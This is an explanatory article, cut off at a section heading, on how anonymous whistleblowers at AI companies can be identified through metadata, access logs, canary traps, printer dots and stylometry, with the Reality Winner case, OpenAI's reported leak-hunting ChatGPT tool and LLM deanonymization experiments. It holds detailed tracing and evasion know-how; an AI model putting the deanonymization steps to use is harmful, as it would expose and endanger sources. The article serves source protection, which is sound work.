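# Anonymous Reporting of Dangerous Practices at AI Companies: Channels, Traces and Legal Protection

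## How an anonymous source can be identified

An anonymous report is a disclosure whose recipient does not know who made it. Such reports matter at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the evidence about safety, especially internal test results, stays inside the company. The source, the insider who reports, has to get the information to somebody who can act on it without leaving anything the employer could use to identify them. Omitting their name from the message is only a small part of that.

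### What an insider might report

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company trains a model that beats its competitors' products. A routine internal test then reveals that a user who gets around the model's safeguards can have it plan and carry out cyberattacks, which the testers expect would cripple critical infrastructure. The company wants to release the model quickly. It adds protections that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold call the legality of this highly uncertain, and they doubt that an employee fired for telling a government agency would have had any remedy under the law as it stood in mid-2025.

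Real cases are usually less clear-cut. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). In November 2026 Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026). Somebody could check how long OpenAI spent on testing, but the employees' view is a judgement, which is harder for an outsider to act on.

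Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without clearance from their joint board for reviewing the safety of releases, according to Madhyamam Online. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's own board, learned of this when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 but later confirmed that they had. Without that employee, OpenAI's board might have learned of the lapse much later or never.

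### The request for a verifiably anonymous process

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because the companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. They also said that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking to anyone except the companies, and that the usual legal protections covered reports of illegal activity, while the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them.

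They also feared retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, legal action or other harm done to someone for reporting. Some of the harm they feared was financial. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The list of signatures is evidence of this fear. Seven people gave their names, and six of them had already left the AI companies where they had worked. Only Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, signed openly as a current employee. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

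The signatories asked companies to commit, among other things, to a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that once an adequate process existed, staff should use it before going public, but said staff should remain free to go public until then. Saunders (2024), another signatory, presented the same principles to the US Senate that September.

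OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. It had opened the line two months earlier. The signatories did not define "verifiably", but their request went beyond a hotline. An employee who calls a company's line has to trust the company's assurance that nobody records the number. With a verifiable process, the employee or an expert the employee trusts could check this.

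According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), anyone hoping for startling allegations in the letter would be disappointed, though the confidentiality agreements might explain why. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press that day was that Microsoft had released GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Any source might also stay vague to avoid being identified, because the dates, figures and project names that make a report credible also reduce the number of people who could have written it.

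### Anonymous and confidential reports

Unlike an anonymous report, a confidential one comes from someone whose name the recipient knows and promises not to reveal. The "anonymous source" in a newspaper is usually confidential in this sense, because the reporter knows the name and only the readers do not. McCauley likewise knew the identity of the employee who approached her.

Confidentiality lets the recipient ask the source questions and judge whether the source was in a position to know. *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports the view of Sandrine Rigaud, a former editor-in-chief of the journalists' network Forbidden Stories. She has said that fact-checking is easier when a source stays to help explain the documents, and that such sources are the exception. But confidentiality also means that the recipient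 has the source's name. A court may order the recipient to disclose it, a thief may find it in a notebook or a phone, or a careless colleague may reveal it.

Either kind of report can go to the employer, a regulator, a support organisation or a journalist. Employers increasingly invite reports about safety as such. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, lists "AI Safety Concerns" separately from misconduct. It also recognises the right of staff to go to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and the California Attorney General's Office. A support organisation gives legal or technical advice and may help to pass a concern on, while a journalist can publish it. These recipients differ in how easily they could identify the author unaided. A manager at the company may quickly recognise who wrote an unsigned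 note, while a journalist may have no idea which of several thousand people it came from.

### Four kinds of trace

Metadata is data about a message or file, as distinct from its content. Networks produce it constantly. An internet provider can record that a certain machine connected to a certain server at 21:14 and sent four megabytes, even if encryption hides what was sent. Devices also have metadata, such as a phone's location or serial number. A text document may carry its author's account name and a history of edits, and a photograph may carry the time it was taken and the camera model.

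An access log records who opened, printed, copied or searched for a file, and when. Companies keep these logs for ordinary security reasons and can check them months later. The source cannot erase them, and often created the incriminating entry by reading a document for work, before thinking of making a report.

Writing style can help identify a source because people have measurable habits, such as sentence length, punctuation and choice of small connecting words. Stylometry uses these habits to identify or compare authors. It needs writing samples from known authors, and an employer has years of employees' emails and chat messages.

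The content of a report can also identify its source. If a report includes a figure that came up in only one meeting, the source was at that meeting or heard about it from someone who was. An employer can create such details deliberately by giving each recipient a slightly different version of a text, so that a leaked copy can be traced to one person. Investigators call this a canary trap.

Much of the technical research on anonymity covers only part of this list. *Towards measuring anonymity* (Díaz, Seys and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes connection anonymity, which hides who is communicating with whom, from data anonymity, which requires removing identifying information from the data exchanged, and it measures only the first. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), the field's standard glossary, assumes in most of its definitions that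 an attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of a message. That simplification is sensible for designing a network, but it leaves out writing style and rare knowledge, which can identify a source inside a company. The access log is also left out, because it lies outside the network.

### Devices that the employer manages

Many companies manage their employees' laptops and phones remotely. Depending on how it is set up, the management software can install programs, list those already installed, copy files, record which sites the user visits, and capture the screen or keystrokes. The company may have similar control over an employee's own phone if the employee has enrolled it to receive work email.

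No reporting channel, however well encrypted, can make up for an employer's control of the source's laptop. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the final recipient can decrypt the message, so a server in between cannot read it. But the source types the message in readable form, and software on the same machine can copy it before it is encrypted. Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers so that no single one knows both the sender and the destination, has the same limit, because the user enters the destination on the laptop. Pfitzmann and Hansen usually assume, for simplicity, that each machine in the system is controlled by one person, its owner. That assumption fails for a company laptop, because the employer owns it and someone else uses it.

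Psst is a nonprofit that helps people inside technology companies and government disclose information. When GIJN tried its submission process, Psst repeatedly reminded users never to use a work device and advised them to consider avoiding human-resources hotlines. Using a personal device protects the sending of a document, but it doesn't remove the log entry created when the source opened that document at work.

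Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, believes technology companies responded to the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen by locking down information and watching employees more closely. Both measures make a source easier to identify, because closer surveillance produces more traces and tighter access means fewer people have read any given document.

### Who is looking

Each of these traces is useful only to someone with access to it. The employer has the staff list, access logs, writing samples and a good idea of who attended which meeting, but it normally cannot see an employee's home connection or the recipient's files.

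Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or a state agency, doesn't know who read an internal document but can observe the times, volumes and destinations of traffic. Tor makes the destination much harder to learn, but it does not always hide that somebody is using Tor. If only one person in an office was using it when the report arrived, that alone is a clue to who sent it. Díaz and colleagues list the timing and length of messages among the clues an attacker can use to assign probabilities to possible senders.

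Encryption does not protect a source from a dishonest or compromised recipient, who has the full text of the message, any attached files with their metadata, and whatever the channel reveals about the sender. An honest recipient can also expose a source, for example by showing a document to the company to ask whether it is genuine. Storage services used to pass files to the recipient deserve the same suspicion. Latanya Sweeney, a technologist at Harvard, told GIJN that Haugen had photographed documents and uploaded them to Google Drive to get them to a reporter, which involved "a lot of trust in Google".

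Díaz and colleagues distinguish an external attacker, who can only tap or tamper with the communication lines, from an internal one, who controls part of the system. Someone watching the network is an external attacker, and a corrupt recipient is an internal one. The employer starts outside the channel but moves inside it as soon as the source logs in from a company laptop. All three parties can also combine their information, willingly or not. If a leaked document comes back to the employer, it is far more useful for identifying the source when the employer can compare it with the access log.

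### The anonymity set and its measurement

The anonymity set is the group of people who could, on the evidence available, be the source. Pfitzmann and Hansen define a person as anonymous when an attacker cannot sufficiently identify that person within the set. The set differs between attackers because they have different evidence. For a journalist it may be everyone at the company, while for the employer it may be a single team.

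They add that the set of possible sources normally only shrinks, since it would be rash to assume that an attacker forgets anything. If a company hires 500 people the week after a report arrives, the set does not grow, because none of them could have sent it.

A convenient measure of the set of suspects is the base-2 logarithm of its size, in bits, because successive losses can then be added together. Each bit corresponds to one yes-or-no question that cuts the set in half. A set of 2 people has 1 bit, a set of 1,024 has 10, and a set of one has 0.

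The measure works only while all the suspects are equally likely. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, and Díaz and colleagues independently proposed replacing it with entropy, which takes account of unequal suspicion. If pᵢ is the probability that person i is the source, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H equals log₂ N, the simple measure, when all N people are equally likely to be the source. It falls towards zero as one person becomes far more likely than the others, even though N has not changed.

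However, entropy is an average over the group, and a source cares about their own risk. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that enlarging the rest of the set does not help "likely suspects". Díaz and colleagues divide H by its maximum, log₂ N, to get a score between 0 and 1, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as an adequate minimum. With two suspects, a split of 75% to 25% meets that minimum, though few employees would feel adequately protected at 75%.

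### An invented example

Suppose an unsigned report about a suppressed safety test at a company with 3,000 staff reaches a regulator, and the company obtains a copy. At first, any of the staff could have written it, so the author has 11.6 bits of anonymity.

The report quotes an internal document that 60 people opened, according to the access log. It also mentions a manager's remark, which nobody wrote down, about why the test should stay out of the summary. Of the 60, 12 knew about the remark.

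| Evidence | People left | Bits left | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff list | 3,000 | 11.6 | – |
| Access log | 60 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Unwritten detail | 12 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

(The bits are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

The company now compares the report with old emails from the 12 employees. Suppose the report's style is 30 times as probable if one particular employee wrote it as if any one of the other 11 did. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence, gives that employee a weight of 30 and each colleague a weight of 1. The weights total 41, so the probability that the employee is the source is 30/41, or about 73%, and the probability for each colleague is about 2.4%. The entropy falls to roughly 1.8 bits, about the same uncertainty as with three or four equally likely suspects.

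No single trace identified the source. On the access log alone, each reader of the document had a 1-in-60 chance of being the source. The style evidence, applied to the whole company, would have given a probability of only 30/3,029, or about 1%. The actual figure was much higher because the two earlier steps had already ruled out 2,988 people. The company never intercepted a message, so every number in the calculation would have been the same even if the source had used Tor, strong encryption and a new laptop.

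The calculation can also point to an innocent person. Even if the 30-to-1 figure is right, there is a 27% chance that one of the other 11 wrote the report. The figure may well be too high, because people who work together pick up each other's phrases. If the true ratio is 5 to 1, the probability that the leading suspect wrote the report falls from 73% to 5/16, or 31%. The list of 12 may also be incomplete. Somebody could have read the document over a colleague's shoulder and heard about the remark at lunch, leaving no entry in the log. If there was an even chance, before the styles were compared, that the source was such a person, and that person's style matches no better than the other 11 do, the 73% drops to about 57%. An employer can sideline or dismiss someone without meeting a criminal court's standard of proof, and an employee who did not write the report may have no way of proving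 it.

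## Two leak investigations: Reality Winner in 2017 and OpenAI's search tool in 2026

An organisation looking for the source of a leak usually starts by listing the people who had access to the leaked material, then checks that list against other evidence, such as who had been in touch with the reporter. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this with its own logs in 2017. Four days after a news outlet contacted the agency, the FBI was questioning a contractor named Reality Winner. In 2026 a reporter reported that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT to draw up such a list.

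### How investigators found Winner

Winner began working at an NSA facility in Georgia in February 2017. On 9 May she printed a Top Secret report about Russian hacking that the agency had issued four days earlier, and she later mailed it to the news website The Intercept. *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017) describes how investigators traced her. It is a sworn statement that FBI agent Justin Garrick made to obtain a warrant for her arrest.

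The journalists unintentionally triggered the investigation. According to the Wikipedia article *Reality Winner*, they contacted the NSA about their coming story on 30 May and gave it a copy of the document to confirm that it was genuine. The agency recognised its report of 5 May and noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand.

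The agency then checked who had accessed the report since its release and found that six people, including Winner, had printed it. A search of the six desk computers found email contact with the outlet only on Winner's. Garrick spoke to Winner at her home on 3 June, and she admitted printing the report, taking it out of the office and mailing it. She pleaded guilty in 2018, and a court sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

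The Wikipedia article describes the six as people who had accessed the report, but Garrick's figure is for those who printed it. He gave no number for those who only read it on screen. If the outlet had read the text over the phone instead of sending a copy, the NSA would still have recognised the report. But it would have seen no creases and would have had to consider everyone who had opened the file.

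The document was leaked by post, not in the emails, and Garrick did not describe what the emails contained. On their own they would have been weak evidence, because people write to news sites for many innocent reasons. They were much stronger evidence because the print log had already cut the list to six people. Suppose one employee in a hundred had emailed a news site from a work computer. In a workforce of 3,000 that would be 30 people, but the chance of finding at least one of them among six employees picked at random would be only about 6%.

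The search of six desk computers would have missed a colleague who had photographed the report on a screen or picked up somebody else's printout, but Winner's admission ruled out those possibilities.

The NSA's logs also recorded how Winner found the report. Emptywheel's *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing* quotes the FBI's request for a search warrant, which described searches she made on the classified system on 9 May that led her to it. She printed no other intelligence report that month. Records like these can show who accessed a report and which of those people had an ordinary reason to. At an AI company, a search by someone on another team who had heard a rumour about a test report stands out among entries from engineers who opened it for a project.

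The Intercept (2017) stated that the document had arrived "completely anonymously" and that it did not know the sender. It also cautioned that the FBI's claims were unproven. Winner's report was therefore anonymous in the strict sense, but the NSA could trace it to her using only the copy the journalists had given the agency.

### The printer's yellow dots

Many people believe that the printer gave Winner away. Colour laser printers commonly add a pattern of tiny, almost invisible yellow dots to each page. According to CBS News, the leaked pages carried a repeating grid of 15 by 8 dots that encodes the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The digital-rights group EFF traces the practice to secret agreements between governments and printer makers, who said it was originally meant to help investigate counterfeit money.

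After the outlet published a scan of the report, Robert Graham decoded the dots on his blog, Errata Security (2017), with a tool EFF had built. The dots encoded a time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017, the day Garrick said Winner had printed the report. Graham pointed out that the NSA logs every job on its printers, so the agency could match the dots to one person.

Nobody has shown that the printer dots led the FBI to Winner, and EFF thought it quite possible that they played no part. Garrick did not mention them in his affidavit, but he wrote that it left out some of what he knew, so they may still have been used. The FBI questioned Winner two days before the scan was published, so the published scan cannot have led to her. If the dots did, investigators must have read them on the copy that the NSA received on 30 May.

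Even if investigators used the dots, they may have gained little. They already knew from the print log that six people had printed the report, and the dots could at most have singled out one of the six, as the emails did. The dots would have been more useful if hundreds of people had printed it. If a page were printed at a copy shop, the dots would lead investigators to the shop's machine, but they would still have to find the customer some other way.

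Graham advised sources to print or scan in black and white, or to convert the image afterwards. A reader replied that traces of the dots can survive as faint grey and reappear when someone raises the contrast. Another answered that converting the image to pure black and white, with no greys, should remove them. Both methods may fail with newer printers. EFF obtained documents describing a later generation of the technology, which apparently shifts dots that the printer would print anyway instead of adding yellow ones.

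### OpenAI's search tool

In February 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at the technology news site The Information, wrote that OpenAI's security staff use a custom ChatGPT to catch people who leak to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the staff give the text to the tool, which can read internal documents, emails and Slack messages. It suggests files or chat channels that contain the published facts and shows who had access to those files or channels.

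The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way or what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder suggested that it might be related to an internal agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented. The agent draws on Slack messages and Google Docs and lets employees analyse data by asking questions in plain language. This link is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a company that has connected a chatbot to all its files for everyday work needs little more to search them for the source of a leak.

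| | NSA, 2017 | OpenAI, as reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | A copy of the leaked document | The text of a published article |
| How investigators find the original | They recognise their own report | ChatGPT searches files, Slack and email for the same facts |
| List of suspects | Six people who printed it | People with access to the matching files or channels |
| Second piece of evidence | Email contact with the outlet | None reported |
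| Outcome | Admission and arrest | Unclear |

The two short accounts of the tool describe its access data differently, and the difference matters to a source. The Decoder described a list of people who had access, which might mean everyone with permission to open a file. The summary of Palazzolo's article refers to access logs, which record who opened it. The Information has described OpenAI as a company of 3,000 people who constantly use Slack. If a fact appeared in a channel open to all of them, a list of permissions would rule out nobody, while a log might narrow the search to a few dozen people.

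A language model helps most with finding the original text. The NSA had the leaked document itself, whereas a company reading the news has only a reporter's paraphrase. Suppose an article reveals that testers got nine days to examine a new model. The original might be a Slack message reading "evals run 14 to 23 March, sorry all". A search for "nine days" would miss it, but a language model can recognize that the two describe the same thing. Such systems often turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software retrieves the closest matches, and the model reads them. OpenAI's tool may work differently.

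The other change is that a search takes less time and expertise. An investigator working by hand would need to know the company's projects well and might spend days on one article, so the company would save the effort for serious leaks. Software that searches in minutes can check every article, including those from last year.

The company can then compare the results. Suppose three articles match documents that 200, 150 and 150 of the 3,000 staff had opened. If opening one document were unrelated to opening another, about 10 people would be on the first two lists by chance (200 × 150 / 3,000), and an average of 0.5 would be on all three. A source behind all three articles would therefore share that overlap with few, if any, others. In practice the overlap would be larger, because people on the same team read the same documents.

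### How the search can point to the wrong person

If the three articles came from three different people, the same comparison would mislead an investigator who assumed a single source. The investigator would suspect the one person on every list, who might be a manager or a security reviewer who reads everything.

The tool can also identify the wrong document as the source of a leak. It searches what people wrote down, so a source who only heard the fact in conversation may not be on the list of the document's readers. The fact may have come from an investor, a contractor or a partner company, who may not use the company's Slack. Reporters often put a story together from several people, so it is possible that no single employee knew all of it.

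After an article about a secret project appears, curious colleagues look the project up, and they will wrongly join the list of suspects unless the investigator excludes log entries made after publication. The model can also make mistakes, such as matching a figure to a different project with a similar delay. The resulting list of names looks convincing because it appears beside a real document, even when that document is the wrong one.

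A careful investigator would therefore want independent evidence before accusing anyone, as the NSA did. But at an AI company, contact with outsiders is poor evidence of leaking, because safety researchers talk to colleagues at universities, other companies and nonprofits as part of their work, and some of those colleagues also talk to reporters.

### Investigations at Meta and OpenAI

Companies rarely explain how they find sources. In February 2025 Meta told Quartz that it had fired roughly 20 employees after investigating leaks and expected to fire more. It did not disclose what they had leaked or to whom. Its spokesperson said that leaking broke company policy "no matter the intent". That wording makes no exception for an employee who reports a danger.

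In an earlier case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he disputed this and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had removed the confidential material first, and OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) in 2027–2028. The company also called him unforthcoming because he could not remember everyone he had shared the document with. The document was a Google Doc, and Google Docs lists the accounts that can open a file, so OpenAI may not have needed him to remember.

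The inquiry that led OpenAI to dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026 also reportedly began with a published article, though Free Press Journal's account does not mention the search tool.

Companies have reasons other than catching whistleblowers to keep detailed logs. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some employees had been raising concerns about the company's security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A company that tightens its security against spies will probably record more of what its staff open and copy, and it can use the same records to look for someone who reported a suppressed safety test.

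An employer can also lose control of its records. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked* (2026) reports that Meta suspended an employee-monitoring programme in June 2026 after a security failure exposed sensitive data, including workers' private messages. Meta had set up the programme to gather training data for AI, not to hunt for leaks. But a colleague or hacker who can read such a log may learn who has been in touch with a reporter.

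### Canary traps and hidden marks

In a canary trap, an employer gives each person a slightly different copy of a document, so a leaked copy shows whose it was even if the employer does not know who opened the document. In October 2022 Elon Musk wrote that Tesla had caught a leaker in 2008 with emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences, as NDTV reported. One space stands for 0 and two for 1, so the spaces form a binary number. Each additional gap between sentences doubles the number of possible versions. Nine gaps give 512, which The Intercept (2022) noted was more than enough for Tesla's staff of under 400.

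The story may not be true. The leak was a letter from an insider to the blog Valleywag, stating that Tesla had only about $9 million in cash. Marks in the company's emails would not by themselves identify the employee who wrote the letter. The Intercept recounts a different explanation from Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk, in which Musk retyped the letter, printed it and searched the printer logs for a job of the same size. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that investigators had taken fingerprints from a page near a copier.

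Gawker reported in 2009 that Tesla had tried such a trap and failed. Musk sent each employee an email with slightly different wording, such as "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others, expecting that someone would pass it to the press. Tesla's general counsel then apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Employees could now compare it with theirs to find the differences, or leak the lawyer's version instead of their own.

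The lyrics website Genius used the same idea when it suspected Google of copying its lyrics into search results. It mixed straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red-handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's results.

Other marks are harder to see. An employer can replace a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", or insert zero-width characters, which a computer stores but does not display. Both usually survive copying and pasting. Emails sent to a group address can also be marked. The Intercept described a hypothetical system that removes everyone but one person from the group, sends that person a unique version, and repeats this for each member. Each recipient would think everyone had received the same email.

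Marks in the wording last longest, and an employer needs few of them. If a memo has 12 places where the writer can choose between two equivalent wordings, such as "begin" or "start", there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible versions, enough for each of 3,000 staff to get a different one. A journalist who prints the whole memo identifies its recipient. A quotation containing only six of the choices, which have 2⁶, or 64, combinations, narrows the staff to about 47 people. If the access log also shows that only 60 people opened the memo, the same quotation leaves the source and, on average, about one other person.

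Preparing and tracking thousands of versions of a memo used to be a lot of work, but a language model can now produce natural-sounding variants in bulk. The published accounts of OpenAI's tool do not describe this use.

Sources can defend themselves by comparing copies, as Tesla's employees could after the lawyer's email. Two people with randomly assigned versions will find differences in about six of the 12 places and can rewrite those. Their copies match in the other six, so they have no reason to suspect them, but those six places still narrow the staff to about 47 people, including both of them. With three copies, about three places still match, which narrows the staff to about 375 people. But each comparison requires telling another colleague about the plan to leak.

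An employer can plant a fact instead of a phrase. For example, it might tell one suspect about an invented product feature and wait for the feature to appear in the press. Rewording the leak does not protect the source, because the fact itself identifies them. A journalist can protect the source by checking the fact with somebody else before publishing, but The Intercept warned that this person may mention the question to someone at the company and expose the source.

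### What cleaning a document removes

The simplest precaution is to delete a file's metadata. In one of several mistakes that Errata Security listed, Vice revealed where the fugitive software entrepreneur John McAfee was hiding by publishing a photograph that still contained its GPS coordinates. In another, The New York Times put a black bar over part of a document leaked by Edward Snowden but left the text underneath in the file. A program that deletes only metadata may miss such text because it is part of the document's content.

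Retyping a document into a new plain-text file removes creases, printer dots, fonts, lookalike letters and zero-width characters. It also removes spacing marks, provided the typist does not copy them. A reader of Graham's post recalled that Greenpeace had retyped leaked documents on TTIP, a proposed trade agreement between the United States and the European Union, before releasing them. The new file has its own metadata, which somebody still has to clean. Any marks in the wording also remain, because retyping keeps the wording the same.

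Paraphrasing removes marks in the wording if the source thoroughly rewrites every sentence. But it also replaces the original author's style with the source's own, which is another trace.

| What could identify the source | Deleting metadata | Retyping | Paraphrasing in a new file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's name and editing history in the original file | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Printer dots and creases in a scan | Left | Removed | Removed |
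| Spacing marks and invisible characters | Left | Removed if the typist does not copy them | Removed |
| Marks in the wording | Left | Left | Mostly removed |
| Fact known to few people | Left | Left | Left |
| Employer's access and print logs | Left | Left | Left |

These steps would do little against a search like the one reported at OpenAI. The tool takes a news article, in which a journalist has usually paraphrased the source already, and searches for facts rather than particular wording. It could find the origin of "nine of the 14 safety tests failed" just as well if the source had worded it differently. The Intercept suggests that journalists sometimes leave a document out of a story. Even then, it warns, employers may have access records or video of an employee copying the document.

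A source can hide a rare fact only by making it less precise or leaving it out. Perhaps 12 people know that nine tests failed, while 400 know that the results were poor. A report with the vaguer statement could have come from many more people, but it is less useful to a regulator. A regulator who knows that nine tests failed can ask for those specific results, and the company would struggle to reply with a general assurance. Cleaning a document has a similar drawback, because the recipient cannot easily tell a retyped page from an invented one and may check with the company, as The Intercept did with the NSA.

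A source can also wait before sending a report. One that six people have printed this week may have 60 readers next month, which would make the source harder to identify. Waiting helps less if the employer can see that the source was one of the first to open the report, and it may be no use if the company plans to release the model within days.

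## Experiments on identifying authors by their writing

A source who paraphrases a document leaves their own style in the text. Researchers have studied for decades how well style identifies a writer. Language models have recently made it much easier to compare texts, and they can use a text's subject matter as well as its style.

### How stylometry works

Stylometry relies mainly on choices that people make without thinking. Function words such as "the", "and" and "this" have little meaning of their own, so their frequency depends less on the subject than the frequency of a word like "cyberattack" does. Programs also count sequences of two or three characters, which reflect word endings, spellings and habits such as putting a space before a dash. Other measurements include punctuation, sentence length and the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

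Burrows's Delta, a common measure of stylistic distance, averages the differences in how often two texts use many frequent words, with each difference measured in standard deviations (the typical distance from the average). Suppose an unsigned report uses "which" nine times per 1,000 words, and the staff average is five with a standard deviation of two. The report is then two standard deviations above average. An employee whose emails are 1.8 standard deviations above average is a closer match on this word than one whose emails are 0.5 below.

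Other programs, called classifiers, learn from signed samples which combinations of writing habits distinguish each person. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, used a classifier that relied on about 550 measurements of a text, roughly 400 of them counts of function words. It learned from roughly 7,000 words of earlier writing by each candidate. A classifier like this chooses the best match from its list of candidates, even if the real author is not on it.

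A newer method replaces the counts with language models. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on the books of each of eight novelists. They measured how well each model predicted the words of a book it had not seen. The model trained on that book's author always predicted best, so the method matched every book correctly.

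Part of that success came from vocabulary and subject matter. The models reliably identified five of the eight authors when given only the function words, six when given only the other words, and three when given only the sequence of parts of speech. The researchers trained each model on about 640,000 words and word pieces and tested it on whole novels. A company may hold that much writing by an employee who writes a lot, but a report to a regulator is far shorter than a novel.

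### Early experiments

In 2012 Narayanan and colleagues tested stylometry on about 100,000 blogs. According to Wang and colleagues, the method identified the right author about 20% of the time, compared with once in 100,000 attempts for random guessing. Because it was usually wrong, it is more useful for deciding whom to investigate than for proving who wrote something.

The same year, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt published an experiment on writers who try to hide their style. They recruited 45 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier writing and then wrote two essays of about 500 words. In one they tried to disguise their usual style, and in the other they imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*. With 40 candidate authors, the best program correctly identified who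 wrote about 82% of the earlier samples, but on the disguised essays it did little better than chance, and sometimes worse.

That comparison exaggerated the effect of the disguises. A person's earlier samples often covered similar subjects, which made them easy to match with each other, while the essays were on new subjects. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an added control group, who wrote an essay on a set topic without being told to hide their style. With ten candidates, the program correctly attributed only 37% of the control group's essays. A source who writes about an unfamiliar subject in an unfamiliar format may therefore get some protection without trying to disguise their style.

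### Matching people by what they write about

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find the person behind a pseudonymous account. It reported precision, the share of the method's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of all the people sought that it correctly names. The method can decline to answer, so it can raise its precision by naming fewer people.

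One experiment used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each member's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 of the 338 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its identifications were correct. Processing each profile cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent correctly identified 25% to 52% of people, and 72% to 90% of its identifications were correct.

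The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They ran it on the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It identified nine, got two wrong and gave no name for the other 22. Nobody had a list of the true names, so the researchers judged the matches by hand and could not be sure of the count. These scientists resemble an anonymous source more closely than the forum members do, because Anthropic had tried to hide who they were.

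A web agent depends on a search engine whose workings are hidden, so the researchers also built a method they could study step by step:

1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and lists details that might identify them, such as jobs, interests, places and turns of phrase.
2. Search: software finds the candidates whose profiles are closest in meaning to that list.
3. Reason: a language model compares the best candidates, often the top 100, and picks one or none. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
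4. Calibrate: the method ranks its answers by confidence and drops the weaker ones until it reaches the desired precision.

They compared this with an older technique, which had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews by matching structured data.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision, older technique | Recall at 99% precision, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of a person on LinkedIn | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
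| Match Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |

In the LinkedIn test, the search step alone reached only 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the candidates. People who had revealed more were also much easier to identify. At 90% precision, the method identified 3.1% of the film fans who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

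Lermen and colleagues describe content as their main signal, so most of this work is not stylometry, which traditionally tries to cancel out the effect of shared topics. Someone who mentions a university in one post, a city in another and a former employer in a third can be easy to find, even if their prose is plain.

The profiles were also easier to identify than those in real cases would be. Some tests used forum accounts that people had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and these people probably reveal more than someone who is hiding. The other tests split one person's account in two, which makes the halves more alike than a public account and a secret one would be. Lermen and colleagues therefore expect their recall figures to be too high for real cases, though they think the rate of false accusations would be similar.

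### The size of the list and who is on it

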